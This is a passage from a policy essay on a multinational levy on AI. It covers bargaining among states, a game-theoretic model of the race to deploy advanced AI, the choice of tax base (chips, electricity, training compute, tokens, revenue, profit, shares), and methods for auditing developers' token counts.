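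China is a home state too, and it can tax its own developers as it likes. Its main leverage comes from materials. It supplies 70% of American rare-earth imports, and in May its exports were still about half what they were before it restricted them, according to Tech Times. Its interest in a levy would depend on how far it trails the United States in AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and argues that the incentives to sign an agreement may be sensitive to that gap. A charge on revenue might suit Beijing because it would probably fall more heavily on American companies, but a charge on computing time might not, because Chinese firms already have trouble getting enough of it. Chinese diplomats would also gain less from arguing that their legislature would never agree because, as Putnam notes, an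 entrenched dictatorship can't plead domestic opposition as credibly as a democracy can.

The EU's bargaining power comes from access to its customers. Irwin and colleagues point out that it put its data protection law and its AI Act into force despite American opposition, and argue that the superpowers would find a token tax shared by a "coalition of the willing" much harder to veto than one country's tax. The value of the EU's outside option, taxing alone, depends on how much AI supply would shrink. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, revenue keeps rising as the levy goes from zero to 40%, although a growing part of it is lost as AI supply shrinks. That is only a simulation, and it doesn't count the cost of retaliatory tariffs. The EU also has a very small win-set, since its tax laws need the consent of every member government. Its negotiators could fairly say that they had no room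 to concede, but one unwilling member could block the whole agreement.

A few states without frontier developers have cheap electricity and land, and a company that wants to build a data centre there has to deal with the government. These governments could refuse permits, or offer power at a good price to companies that pay the levy. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes another role, which "technological swing states" could play. When the great powers can't verify each other's AI capabilities or promises, a technically able middle power that both trust could certify them and mediate. Such states would be needed to check what companies owed under a levy, and they could ask for a share of the money in return.

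Most poor countries have neither of these advantages. Their outside option is close to zero and they need revenue soon, so both Nash's theory and Rubinstein's would give them little. They could do better by negotiating as a bloc, if the bloc held together. The two superpowers may prefer to negotiate with fewer countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by researchers, makes the United States and China the first members of its governing council and would add other states that have significant power or specific leverage over AI development. The draft favours having few parties so that the agreement can be adapted more quickly. A levy meant to pay for access in poorer countries would be hard to negotiate that way, because those countries would not be present.

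### A levy between rivals in a race

The United States and China are also competing to build more capable systems, and each may fear losing that race more than it fears an accident. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two countries deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning a system able to do all the intellectual work that people do. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and worth V, and the rival gets a share S of that value. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each country D, whichever of them deployed the system. Their expected payoffs are:

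- first to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected cost of disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. It cancels out when a country compares going first with coming second, so going first is better as soon as V is greater than

V₁ = I ÷ [(1 − 2S)π].

Compared with a world in which nobody deploys, though, the first country gains only if its payoff is above zero. That requires V to be greater than

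V₂ = [I + (1 − π)D] ÷ [(1 − S)π].

Tan calls the values between V₁ and V₂ the "suicide region", where a country expects to lose by deploying but deploys anyway to avoid coming second.

Let the cost be 1, the probability of success 0.8 and the cost of disaster 5, so that the expected cost of disaster is also 1. If the winner keeps everything, the region runs from V = 1.25 to V = 2.5. When V is 2, the first country expects 1.6 − 1 − 1 = −0.4 and the second expects −1, so each would rather go first. Doubling the cost of disaster leaves the lower threshold unchanged and raises the upper one to 3.75.

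Sharing the prize makes it smaller:

| Rival's share of the prize | Racing starts at (V₁) | Deploying is worth it from (V₂) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| 5% | 1.39 | 2.63 |
| 20% | 2.08 | 3.13 |
| One third | 3.75 | 3.75 |

The region closes when the rival's share reaches (1 − π)D ÷ [I + 2(1 − π)D], which is one third with these numbers. A worse disaster raises this threshold toward one half.

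Sharing the prize through a levy of a few per cent would therefore do almost nothing to slow the race. Even if the whole 5% went to the rival, the region would be about as wide as before. Under most proposals the rival would get much less, because the money would go to a common fund or stay with the government that collected it. A levy also falls on commercial income, while V in the model includes military and political dominance. With the other numbers unchanged, a 5% share would be enough only if the disaster cost less than about 0.28, roughly a quarter of the cost of deploying the system.

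Tan suggests a "windfall clause", a treaty under which the winner pays part of its gains to the loser. But the model's stark results depend on the assumption that the winner dominates the loser in every domain, and a country with that much power could refuse to pay, however large the agreed share. The rival would be more secure if it held its share before the race ended, for example as stock in the leading companies or guaranteed access to their systems.

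Tan also considers a deposit that a developer would pay before deployment and forfeit if it went ahead without an independent safety certificate. To align private decisions with the interests of both countries, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the disaster, or 10 in this example. Tan accepts that nobody could post that much against a global catastrophe, but a smaller deposit would still raise the value at which racing starts. It would affect the race more directly than a levy of the same size on all AI revenue, because a developer could keep the money by getting the certificate.

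The race result depends on each country expecting the other to deploy. When V is 2, a country sure its rival would hold back would get 0 by holding back too, which is better than −0.4. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the choice before the race begins, in which mutual restraint can last if the harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of being first. Tan replies that the race is already under way, but also concludes that reliable monitoring would let a leader slow down while its rival was far behind. Monitoring could backfire near the end, when a country that sees its rival about to finish may rush out an unsafe system. Even so, a small levy would probably do more good by paying for inspectors than by compensating the loser, since inspectors cost far less than a third of the prize.

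The money could also go to research that makes success more likely. Raising the probability of success from 80% to 90% lowers the share needed to close the region from a third to a quarter. If the share were only 5%, the probability would have to be about 99%.

### A fee that companies would choose to pay

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) builds on this model and proposes a way to fund such research without the power to tax. AI labs could gain by sharing computing power, data or research findings, but Kapelko argues that they rarely do because it costs too much to find a good match, agree on who owns the results and check that the other lab is complying. A matchmaker would do this work, charge a fee for each deal and spend the fees on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend.

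Suppose two labs would gain 20 between them by cooperating but would spend 15 arranging it themselves. They would pay a matchmaker any fee below 15 to arrange it for them. At a fee of 10, each lab gains 5, compared with 2.5 without the matchmaker. Once the labs know each other, they could cut the matchmaker out and save 5 each, but it would then exclude them from later deals. With only a few labs in the industry, each can expect many more deals, so each would lose more from being excluded than it saved.

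Cooperation also speeds the labs up, which makes an accident more likely. Kapelko would therefore set the fee equal to the extra damage expected from each deal, as a corrective tax does. This amount grows with the cost of the disaster and could exceed what the labs would pay. Kapelko assumes that the gains from cooperating are much larger than any reasonable fee but gives no estimate of the damage. If the correct fee were 30 in the example above, the labs would make no deal, which would be the right result for a corrective tax but would bring no money into the fund.

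The fund could also do harm, because some safety research makes AI systems more capable as well. Kapelko shows that if too much of the work has this effect, arranging more deals can't fix the scheme, and proposes funding only projects that score low on a measure of their overlap with general capabilities. Kapelko acknowledges that some important fields, including the study of how models work inside, have no agreed test of this kind.

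Between states, the scheme faces a simpler obstacle, because sharing computing power between an American and a Chinese lab is close to what American export controls are meant to prevent. The matchmaker might work among American companies, which could then fund research that benefits everyone, but Washington would have to change its policy before the matchmaker could connect the two main rivals.

### Paying states to join

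Home states need something else in return for agreeing to a levy negotiated between governments. In the earlier case of 20 states, the two home states pay 10 units each and end up 4 worse off, while the other 18 states gain 6 each. If the two home states bargained together against the other 18, and neither side would gain anything without a deal, Nash's solution would split the total gain of 100 evenly. The home states would go from −8 to 50, so the other states would have to pay them 58 units, almost three times the 20 the levy raises.

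No parliament is likely to vote for that, and much of what the 18 states gain would be safety, which they can't hand over as cash. The calculation still shows why side payments might take up more of the talks than the levy itself. It also gives market states another reason to prefer a levy on users' spending, since they would then owe the home states less.

Paying for consent also gives governments a reason to hide how much they want the levy. A state that would have joined for nothing can pose as a reluctant one and ask for the same payment. Putnam reports that governments are generally poor at judging each other's domestic politics, so other states would have trouble spotting the pretence.

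Putnam argues that the value of a side payment lies in the votes it changes, so a small concession to undecided legislators is worth more than a large one to a committed supporter. President Carter's White House offered public works projects, among other things, to win over wavering senators on the Panama Canal Treaty. For a levy, the equivalent might be money for power lines in states where data centres have pushed up electricity bills.

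Governments can also compensate each other by linking issues. At the Bonn summit of 1978, Carter promised to end price controls on American oil, a step most domestic political actors opposed, and Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies. Faster growth abroad was expected to create American export jobs, which Carter could not have delivered through domestic politics alone.

The United States and China already include AI in packages of this sort. At their September 2026 summit they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also reached consensus on better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction, and China planned to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). In November they added "minimum guardrails" for AI, along with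 roughly $60 billion in tariff reductions and more Chinese purchases of American farm products, BigGo Finance reported. Neither account mentions a levy, but governments can trade purchases of coal and farm products for a concession on AI. Other countries could offer different things. The EU could give up national taxes on digital services, and a Gulf state could offer cheap power.

Each added issue also brings in another lobby. During the Law of the Sea talks, the US Defense Department cared most about shipping lanes and the Interior Department about mining the seabed. Putnam warns that if every group sets the position on its own issue, the resulting package will almost certainly be unacceptable abroad. Linkage would also tie the levy to disputes unrelated to AI. The US–China trade truce was due to expire in January 2027 until the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen to maintain it. A levy that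 formed part of such a truce would be at risk every time the truce came up for renewal.

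## What to tax: chips, computing, tokens, revenue, profit or shares

States that wanted a shared levy would have to agree on what to tax, and that choice would largely determine who pays and who gains. A charge on chips would bring money to the countries that sell or import them, while a charge on subscriptions would bring it to the countries where the subscribers live.

The company that sends a tax to the government may not bear its cost. Faivre and Cen distinguish the taxpayer, who legally owes the tax, from the remitter, who hands it over, and from whoever bears the cost once prices have adjusted. Economists call this final division of the cost the incidence of the tax. Suppose a chatbot subscription costs $20 a month and a government charges the developer $2 for each one. If the developer raises its price to $21.50, subscribers bear $1.50 of the levy and the developer bears 50 cents.

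People in market states could help pay for a levy that their governments never agreed to. If the United States charged its developers $2 on every subscription they sold anywhere, and the developers raised their prices by $1.50, a subscriber in Nairobi would pay the extra $1.50 and the US Treasury would keep it.

### Chips

Chips are among the easier things to tax because they are physical objects with a buyer and a price. O'Neil (2025), in *Taxing AI to serve public good*, thought it would be most practical to tax energy, chips or compute time, the most tangible parts of AI development. Ramzanali lists two ways to tax chips: a tax on computing equipment, and a tariff or export fee. Data centre operators, importers or exporters would pay.

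The United States is in the best position to collect a levy on chips. It already claims 25% of the price when Nvidia sells one of its chips to China, and the foreign buyer bears any part of such a fee that Nvidia passes on. An importing country could tax chips at customs, but that would make its own data centres more expensive. A chip levy that each state kept would therefore benefit the United States and few others. Market states would gain only if the money went into a common fund.

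The levy would also miss chips that companies have already installed, giving a company with a large stock an advantage over a new rival that must pay on all of its chips. That advantage would fade, since *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* says the most advanced AI chips become obsolete in roughly two to three years. Once a company has paid, the levy gives it no reason to use the chip more carefully or for less computing.

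### Data centres and their electricity

The local government can tax a data centre's building, equipment, electricity or sales of computing time. Electricity is the simplest to measure because the utility already meters it. The operator pays the tax and probably recovers some of it from the developers who rent its machines.

Faivre and Cen compare an electricity tax with a tax on purchases of computing time. The purchase tax has a large gap because a company that builds its own data centre doesn't buy computing time. A government could close the gap by taxing every hour of use, including a company's use of its own machines. An electricity tax covers training, the running of finished models and in-house facilities without that extra rule. But a meter reading doesn't show whether the electricity powered a chatbot or a search engine, and Faivre and Cen ask whether a search that later supplies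 training data should count as AI.

New data centres can go where the levy doesn't apply. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, by ITIF, an American think tank that opposes such taxes, says AI companies are already looking abroad for sites as American officials resist new construction. It names Brazil and Mexico as the newest hotspots and the United Arab Emirates as a country with long-standing ambitions. A coalition would need at least some of these governments, but they have little reason to join, because a country with cheap power and no frontier developer attracts more data centres when other countries tax theirs.

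An electricity levy encourages companies to use less electricity, which suits the local harms that Faivre and Cen describe but is much less suited to risks that cross borders. A developer that learns to train the same model with half the power pays half the levy, and the model is no safer. States that mainly use AI would get no revenue from this tax base unless they also host the servers.

### Training compute above a threshold

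A levy could single out frontier developers by charging only for training runs that use more than a set amount of compute. The European Union's AI Act and a 2023 American executive order both used training compute as a rough measure of a model's capability and risk. The developer would pay the levy, and the state where it trains or has its headquarters would collect it. Of all the bases, this one comes closest to the moment when a dangerous system might be created. A charge on sales would not cover a model that a company trains but never sells access to.

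Size thresholds are easy to avoid, though. Faivre and Cen call them brittle and expect companies to restructure around them. Suppose a government charges 5% of the full cost of any training run above 100 units of compute, and each unit costs $1 million. A developer would owe nothing on a run of 99 units but $5.05 million on a run of 101, so the two extra units would cost over $7 million instead of $2 million. Many developers would stop at 99, or call the last stage of training a separate project.

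Charging only for the units above the threshold removes the cliff. The run of 101 units would then owe $50,000. Developers would still have some reason to split large runs, and the levy would raise much less from each one. Faivre and Cen also warn against taxing all training. Many small companies take a finished model and train it further for a particular use, and a tax might persuade them to skip the extra training.

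A threshold also goes out of date as developers get more capability from the same compute. An official can revise a national threshold every year, but each revision to an international levy would decide whose companies pay. Chinese and American negotiators would have opposite interests whenever one country's developers used compute more efficiently. Market states would collect little or nothing themselves, so they would favour a compute levy mainly if they wanted the oversight it could fund.

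### Tokens

Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage surcharge on what a provider bills for tokens. At a rate of 10%, a provider that bills a customer $1 for tokens would owe the government 10 cents. The country where the customer receives the bill would collect the surcharge, so a provider couldn't avoid it by moving its servers to a low-tax country. To protect small firms, providers below some level of revenue would pay nothing. They would also set different rates for different families of models, because the same sentence produces different numbers of tokens in different languages and on different systems. Cloud companies would check the token counts.

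They prefer a token tax to a tax on computing operations, which they accept may be easier to audit. Suppose a model writes the code for a website, and the model's developer later finds a way to do this with half the computing. The website is worth as much as before, but a tax on operations would collect half as much. They argue that a token tax would collect the same amount because the number of tokens hasn't changed.

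That argument fits a fixed charge per token better than the percentage they propose. Competition may make tokens cheaper as computing gets cheaper, and a percentage surcharge would then collect less per token. Dave Friedman, a critic quoted in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, says token prices have dropped roughly two-hundredfold a year. If a million tokens cost $10, a 10% surcharge collects $1. After a two-hundredfold fall they cost 5 cents, and the surcharge collects half a cent. A fixed charge of $1 would by then be 20 times the price, so it would need constant revision. A percentage is in effect a sales tax and does not depend on how a token is defined.

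Exempting business use, as Irwin and colleagues propose, weakens their case for the tax. They start from the worry that companies will replace taxed workers with untaxed machines, but a company that replaces its accounts department with AI agents would be buying an exempt business input. The tax would raise some money from people who pay for chatbots but leave employers' incentive to automate unchanged. Faivre and Cen consider taxing companies' purchases of AI to address this incentive, though they note that it could push companies to develop AI in-house.

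A tax on token sales would also miss free services, such as a chatbot funded by advertising. It would miss open-weight models run on private machines too, because anyone can download the published parameters and use the model without buying tokens. Irwin and colleagues treat this as an open problem and suggest an international register of advanced chips. Chinese labs have released many of the strongest open models, so this gap would also favour China over the other home state.

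Market states have the most reason to support this tax, since they would collect it without hosting a developer or a data centre. The United States would collect from its many subscribers, but its companies would also face the charge everywhere else. To address concerns about innovation, Irwin and colleagues suggest that governments phase in the tax only once AI profits have reached transformative levels. That delay would make it a poor way to fund inspectors who are needed now.

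### Developer revenue

A levy on AI developers' revenue is simpler than a token tax and covers advertising and licences as well as metered use. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested a levy of about 3% on revenue from the use of models. Each state could tax the revenue from its own customers, as countries with digital services taxes already do, or the developers' home states could tax all of it.

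A company owes a levy on revenue whether or not it makes a profit. If a developer earns $10 billion and spends $14 billion, a 3% levy raises its loss from $4 billion to $4.3 billion. This helps a fund that needs income now but hurts a new company short of cash. The levy can also apply to the same service twice. Suppose an app company pays a developer $60 for AI and sells the finished service for $100. If both count as AI companies, the developer owes $1.80 and the app company owes $3. A developer that sold the service itself would owe only $3.

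*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* tests a similar 10% levy. Its host country, modelled on Britain, has 2,000 simulated households and buys its AI from a foreign company. Robots take over most routine work and AI takes over nearly all cognitive work. The AI company charges a markup equal to a quarter of the value added by the cognitive part of the economy, or about 13% of national output, and sends it abroad as a licence fee.

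Ordinary corporate tax collects almost nothing in this economy, because the company deducts the licence fee as a business cost and competition wipes out the profit on the machines. The levy on AI value raises 3.7% of output whether 100% or 20% of the AI computing is in the host country. A 30% tax on the licence fee as it leaves the country raises about 3.9% in both cases. The paper also argues, from how such a tax works, that revenue from a tax tied to server location would fall as computing moved abroad, but it doesn't simulate this.

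A 10% rate raises 3.7% of output only if the tax base is 37% of output, so AI produces more than a third of everything in the simulated country. No country is close to that today, and the same levy would now raise far less. The size of the markup is also an assumption, though changing it doesn't affect which taxes work best. The markup describes a future industry, since the paper notes that frontier developers are running at a loss.

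In the simulation, where the foreign company locates its servers matters less than where it records its income. In another run, the company can record its licence income in a low-tax country. With several taxes in force, the host's revenue falls from 7.6% of output to 5.3% as the company gets better at shifting this income. In the version where AI supply shrinks as the levy rises, national output settles at about 78% of its untaxed level. The simulation limits that loss by design, so the figure is only an illustration, but the result shows that a country can keep collecting revenue from a levy that makes it poorer.

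The result helps explain why states would disagree about the tax base. A country that imports AI can tax local sales without worrying much about where the servers are. A state that taxes its own developers' worldwide sales has to worry more about this, because the tax may drive customers to foreign rivals.

### Profit

A tax on profit would currently miss the developers that a frontier levy is meant to reach. Ramzanali reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. The companies that sell them chips and computing or distribute AI products make the profit. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Ramzanali cites effective tax rates of 1.4% for Amazon and 7.9% for Alphabet, compared with an official rate of 21%.

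Governments could instead tax only rents, which are returns above what a company needs to stay in business. In principle, a rent tax does little to discourage investment because it leaves ordinary returns untaxed. Faivre and Cen think frontier AI may produce such rents, since few companies can assemble the necessary chips, energy and talent. The practical problem is separating a large company's AI profits from its other profits. Faivre and Cen mention requiring companies to report AI profits separately or to put their AI business in its own subsidiary. Either rule would depend on the prices a company sets for transactions between its AI business and its other businesses.

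Profit is the easiest base to move between countries on paper, though the global minimum tax on corporate profit tries to limit this. Home states can tax profit more readily than market states can. Governments that dislike a special AI tax would probably find this base the easiest to accept.

### Company shares

The bill text that Senator Bernie Sanders released on 18 June 2026 would require certain AI companies to hand over 50% of their shares once, and a public fund would pay Americans an annual dividend. According to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, the bill covers companies with more than $200 million in gross receipts from AI, including data centres, computing infrastructure, AI services and advanced robotics. "AI services" means developing or selling a model trained above a compute threshold, which the commerce secretary would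 revise each year.

Existing shareholders bear most of this levy. It doesn't add to the cost of serving one more customer, so it gives a company little reason to raise prices. But it has the cliff that Faivre and Cen warn about. A company with $199 million in AI receipts owes nothing, while one with $201 million gives up half its equity. A growing company would have good reason to hold back sales or report less of its revenue as AI receipts.

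The bill would break up mixed companies, giving an AI business 90 days to separate from everything else its owners do, with no shared directors, credit or shareholdings. Its rules on inverted corporations, meaning those that have moved their legal home abroad, would make it harder to avoid the levy by relocating. A company that refused to pay would owe a $1 million penalty as well as the shares.

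Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the government would own companies that it also regulates, buys from, investigates and can prosecute. He adds that the funds of Norway and Alaska draw on resources that their governments already controlled. Supporters of the bill can answer that several of the companies have proposed public funds. OpenAI has suggested one with a stake in AI, and Anthropic has called for national sovereign wealth funds, but neither company agreed in its proposal to give up half its ownership.

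Other countries couldn't simply copy the bill. If the United States and the European Union each took 50% of OpenAI, no shares would be left for its present owners or a third government. A shared version would need a single stake, divided among the participating states. Washington would have to enforce it, and after the first transfer would own an asset it had little reason to share, so market states would gain only what Washington agreed to give them.

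### Whether AI needs a tax of its own

Many economists would reject most of these tax bases. Economic Forces' *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), by the economist Brian Albrecht, starts from a standard result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. They found that governments should raise revenue by taxing what people finally buy, not what businesses use to produce it. Compute is an input into drug research, weather forecasting and fraud detection, so a tax on it raises costs in all of them. Albrecht also argues that investors can put data centres elsewhere, and that if they do, wages fall and workers bear the tax. He finds it plausible that compute deserves a subsidy, because each advance helps other companies for free, though he distrusts such arguments in either direction.

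Irwin and colleagues would exempt business use from a token tax. Albrecht replies that a tax on AI services with that exemption is an ordinary sales tax and should not be called a compute tax. The resemblance to a sales tax may be an advantage for a shared levy, because governments outside the United States already tax foreign digital services as consumption, with the seller collecting the tax at checkout. A coalition could agree on a higher rate for AI subscriptions and collect it the same way.

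Diamond and Mirrlees's result concerns taxes meant to raise revenue. A charge on training runs that endanger other people has a different purpose, and economists commonly accept taxing an input whose use does harm. Albrecht accepts this principle but doubts that it clearly applies to compute, since nobody knows whether the harm from one more unit outweighs its benefit to others. The case for a levy based on danger therefore still rests on a guess about risk.

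His objection that the base is too small is serious for a levy meant to pay every citizen an income, but it hardly affects one that pays for inspectors. He quotes the economist Anton Korinek, who takes the danger to jobs seriously, as saying that a compute tax "would raise a little bit of money". The economic loss from a tax grows roughly with the square of its rate. To raise the same sum from a base one-tenth the size, a government needs ten times the rate, which makes the loss about a hundred times larger for each dollar of base and ten times larger overall.

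Albrecht and ITIF both argue that an American tax would send data centres and training abroad, and ITIF adds that AI would advance just as quickly elsewhere. Both are discussing a tax that the United States adopts alone, so their argument supports a joint levy over a national one. Much would still depend on the countries that stayed out of a joint levy, since data centres and training could move there.

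The problem of defining the tax base is harder to avoid. Albrecht asks whether a processor rendering a video game counts, or a phone correcting its owner's spelling, and expects either a narrow definition that companies avoid or a broad one that covers everything. Faivre and Cen largely agree, and suggest measures such as sales, profits or electricity that don't require a definition of AI. They also suggest taxing companies that advertise themselves as AI companies, which would be easy to administer, but companies could avoid the tax by changing their advertising.

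ITIF also disputes the need for the revenue. It finds that labour's share of American income, now about 57%, would have to fall by 5 percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined, because economic growth enlarges the tax base. The share has historically fallen by about 0.1 points a year. ITIF also estimates that no more than about 8% of jobs are at high risk of automation. If it is right, the United States doesn't need a levy to replace payroll tax, but the case for a levy to fund oversight is unaffected. The historical trend may be a poor guide, however, if AI replaces workers faster than earlier machines did.

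That possibility came up at the International Monetary Fund's annual meetings in Bangkok in October 2026, where one session covered whether governments should put special taxes on computing, energy or AI subscriptions, according to the Thai newspaper report *IMF ถกภาษีเอไอ หวั่นแรงงานถูกแทนที่ทำรายได้รัฐหด กำไรบิ๊กเทคกระจุกตัวไม่กี่ประเทศ* (Bangkokbiznews, 2026). Adrian Brown, who runs Windfall Trust, presented estimates from a stress test for OECD countries that assumes AI displaces 30% of workers over ten years. Government revenue falls by 3 to 4%, or by about 8% if income also moves abroad, and added welfare costs could bring the total strain above 10%. Brown also said that AI could make some goods much cheaper or free, which would shrink the sales that governments tax.

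The Fund's leaders share the worry but do not support the tax. Georgieva told the meetings that AI was a "slow-moving tsunami" that would change how governments raise money as income shifts from labour to capital, according to Khaleej Times' *IMF says AI investment keeps global growth around 3%* (2026). In *Global economic and financial implications of Artificial Intelligence*, IMF economists Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) advise against blunt "robot taxes" and favour stronger taxes on individuals' interest, dividends and other capital income, as The Rio Times reported. Hebous, an IMF economist, and Klemm (2026) similarly call AI-specific taxes ill-suited in *Can Siri and Alexa Pay Taxes?* and prefer to tax the rents of the digital economy.

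Two years earlier, the IMF (2024) similarly called for more generous unemployment insurance and better tax systems to spread AI's gains. It also questioned tax breaks for software and computers that encourage companies to replace workers, in a passage republished by EACCNY, a New York chamber of commerce. On this view, governments should end tax advantages for machines before imposing extra taxes on them.

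The advice to tax capital income works best for countries where the owners of AI companies live. The United States can tax American shareholders' dividends and capital gains, but however heavily Kenya taxes its own residents' capital income, it collects nothing from shareholders in California. According to the IMF note, higher corporate taxes may replace only part of the lost revenue, and the problem is worst in countries that mostly use AI services made elsewhere. Those countries have the strongest reason to want a tax on local sales.

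### Raising $3 billion

Suppose a coalition wants $3 billion a year, which is 300 times the 2026 funding Congress gave the American office that tests AI models. In June, TNW's *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos* put large technology companies' AI investment commitments for 2026 at more than $700 billion. It also reported that SpaceX, which owns xAI, had begun trading at a value of $2 trillion. For tokens, revenue and electricity, the table starts with a tax rate and gives the tax base needed to raise $3 billion at that rate.

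| Base | Starting figure | What would raise $3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in chips and data centres | $700 billion in 2026 | A levy of 0.43% |
| Electricity | A charge of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | 300 billion kilowatt-hours |
| Tokens | A 10% surcharge | $30 billion in taxable bills |
| Developer revenue | A 3% levy | $100 billion in revenue |
| Profit | $404 billion in US corporate tax for 2026 | 0.74% added to every company's tax bill |
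| Shares | SpaceX at $2 trillion | 0.15% of its value each year |

The investment levy has the lowest rate, but 0.43% is enough only if companies spend the full $700 billion within the year and the levy covers all of it. If chips made up half the spending and the levy applied only to them, the rate would be 0.86%. The electricity charge would have to apply to about as much electricity as Britain uses in a year.

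The exemption for business use complicates the token surcharge by shrinking its base. If a third of token bills were for personal use, providers would have to bill $90 billion in total for the coalition to have $30 billion to tax. The 3% rate for a revenue levy comes from Amodei's suggestion. If revenue were half as large, the rate would have to be 6% to raise the same amount.

A tax on profit could not raise $3 billion from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at any rate while they are making losses. The rate in the table would apply to every American corporation, including those with nothing to do with AI, and would raise the official rate from 21% to about 21.16%. Cutting the five large technology companies' tax breaks by 4% would raise the same amount.

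The entry for shares shows the levy as a small yearly charge on one company. Half of SpaceX would be worth $1 trillion on paper, and a fund could raise $3 billion a year by selling 0.3% of it. But SpaceX also builds rockets and satellites, and under the Sanders bill only the separated AI business would count. A share price can also halve in a year, while inspectors' salaries would still have to be paid in full.

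On these numbers, a coalition of the main home states could fund oversight with a levy rate that companies would barely notice. A coalition of market states would need a higher rate, because it could tax only its own customers' spending, but it could start without the United States or China. The table below shows the trade-off for each tax base.

| Base | How easily it moves | How easily states can measure it | Who gains |
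|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Slowly, through sales in other countries | Easy at sale or customs; hard to separate AI use | Chip-exporting states, above all the United States |
| Data centres and electricity | Existing sites stay; new ones can go elsewhere | Easy by meter; hard to separate AI use | States that host servers |
| Training compute | Easily, to machines abroad | Needs records from developers or cloud companies | Home states and hosts; others through oversight |
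| Tokens | Little, if the customer's country collects | Hard; free and self-run models escape | Market states |
| Developer revenue | Little by server; more through accounting | Fairly easy for paid services; harder for mixed companies | Market states if they tax local sales; home states if they tax the total |
| Profit | Very easily on paper | Familiar, but AI profit is hard to separate | Home states and low-tax countries |
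| Shares | Hard to move if the home state acts quickly | Easy for listed companies | The home state |

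## Measuring the base and collecting the money

A common rate is of little use unless each state can tell whether the others are charging it. Suppose a coalition agrees on a levy of 3% of developers' revenue, and one member reports that its developers earned $10 billion and paid $300 million. The other members have to trust the $10 billion figure. They also need to know that the report covers every developer and that the government hasn't returned part of the $300 million as a subsidy.

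Tax offices can't catch all evasion, so they use fines to deter it. If audits catch one cheat in four, a fine of more than three times the unpaid tax makes cheating unprofitable on average. Within one country, the same government audits the company, fines it and keeps the money. Under a shared levy, a frontier developer's home state is best placed to audit it, but may choose not to do so thoroughly if the proceeds go to a fund abroad.

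### Checking token counts

Irwin and colleagues propose a three-stage audit for their token surcharge. Cloud companies, which rent out the machines that many developers' models run on, would carry out most of it. They already record how much computing each customer uses and whether the customer is training a model or running one. Under the plan, they would also log tokens, calculate the tax and report it to the government.

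In the first stage, the cloud company compares the developer's token count with its own logs, without looking inside the model. This is difficult because a developer can split the same text into tokens in several valid ways and report the lowest count. Some models also write long reasoning before they answer, in tokens that outsiders can't see. A developer could also run a cheaper model than the one it names.

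Irwin and colleagues expect a dishonest developer to overcharge its customers while under-reporting to the tax office. If it bills customers for 1.2 million tokens and declares 800,000, its invoices won't match its tax return. Because the surcharge is a percentage of the bill, a tax office with all the invoices wouldn't need to count tokens. But someone has to give it the invoices. Under an ordinary value-added tax, business customers claim back the tax they have paid, which gives the tax office a second record of each sale. Households don't claim the tax back, and the surcharge would fall mainly on them.

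In the second stage, a commission would publish a norm, the average number of tokens per request, for each type of model in each language, and a developer that reported far fewer would pay tax on the norm. The idea comes from oil taxation in countries such as Norway, which taxes producers on an official oil price. If the norm is 1,000 tokens, a developer whose model uses 3,000 could report 1,000 and avoid two-thirds of the tax, while one whose model uses only 500 might be suspected of underreporting and pay double. Averages also work poorly for AI agents, since one request may be a short question and the next a day's programming. The auditor also still has to know which model answered, which the first stage may have failed to establish.

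In the third stage, the law would require developers to show outside auditors how their models generate text. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a statistical test that lets an auditor with that access examine evidence piece by piece until there is enough to accuse the provider. Under certain conditions, the test is guaranteed to catch any provider that misreports, whatever its method, and it rarely accuses an honest one.

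An auditor can only test the calls it knows about, so a developer that left a whole country's customers off its return could still pass by reporting every other call accurately. In *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) designed a system for a related problem, where customers buy AI through brokers whose bills can count one receipt twice and leave out another. The provider issues an authenticated receipt when it accepts a call, and records submitted separately by other parties can reveal calls missing from the bill. A tax office could use the same method to find unreported sales, but only if someone other than the developer had kept a record of them.

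Irwin and colleagues accept that nobody has yet solved the technical problems of the first two stages. For now, every audit would have to go to the third stage, which they intended as a last resort.

### Who would refuse an audit

An inside auditor needs the information that developers most want to keep secret. Irwin and colleagues expect concerns about intellectual property to make such audits hard to legislate. Foreign audits would be harder still, because a developer might suspect that its secrets would reach local competitors or an intelligence service. The US and Chinese governments both treat frontier AI as a strategic asset, and either could forbid its companies to cooperate.

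Using cloud companies as intermediaries solves only part of this problem. The largest ones outside China are American, so a tax office in Brazil would be relying on one American company's account of another. Some developers also run their own clouds, as Google does when it serves its Gemini models from its own data centres. Irwin and colleagues would place the same duties on such a combined company, so Google would be auditing itself. Secure hardware might help. Du and colleagues propose a system in which a provider can do its metering in a sealed part of a processor that can prove which program it ran. A foreign tax office could then check the proof without reading the developer's records.

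When firms run open-weight models on their own servers, no cloud company is involved. Irwin and colleagues treat this as tax evasion, but their tax exempts business use, so a firm that ran such a model to do its own accounts would owe nothing anyway. The loss would come instead from consumer services that companies build on self-hosted models. Paid services leave a trail of payments, but free ones don't. A levy that covered business use would lose much more revenue.

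### Meters in the chips

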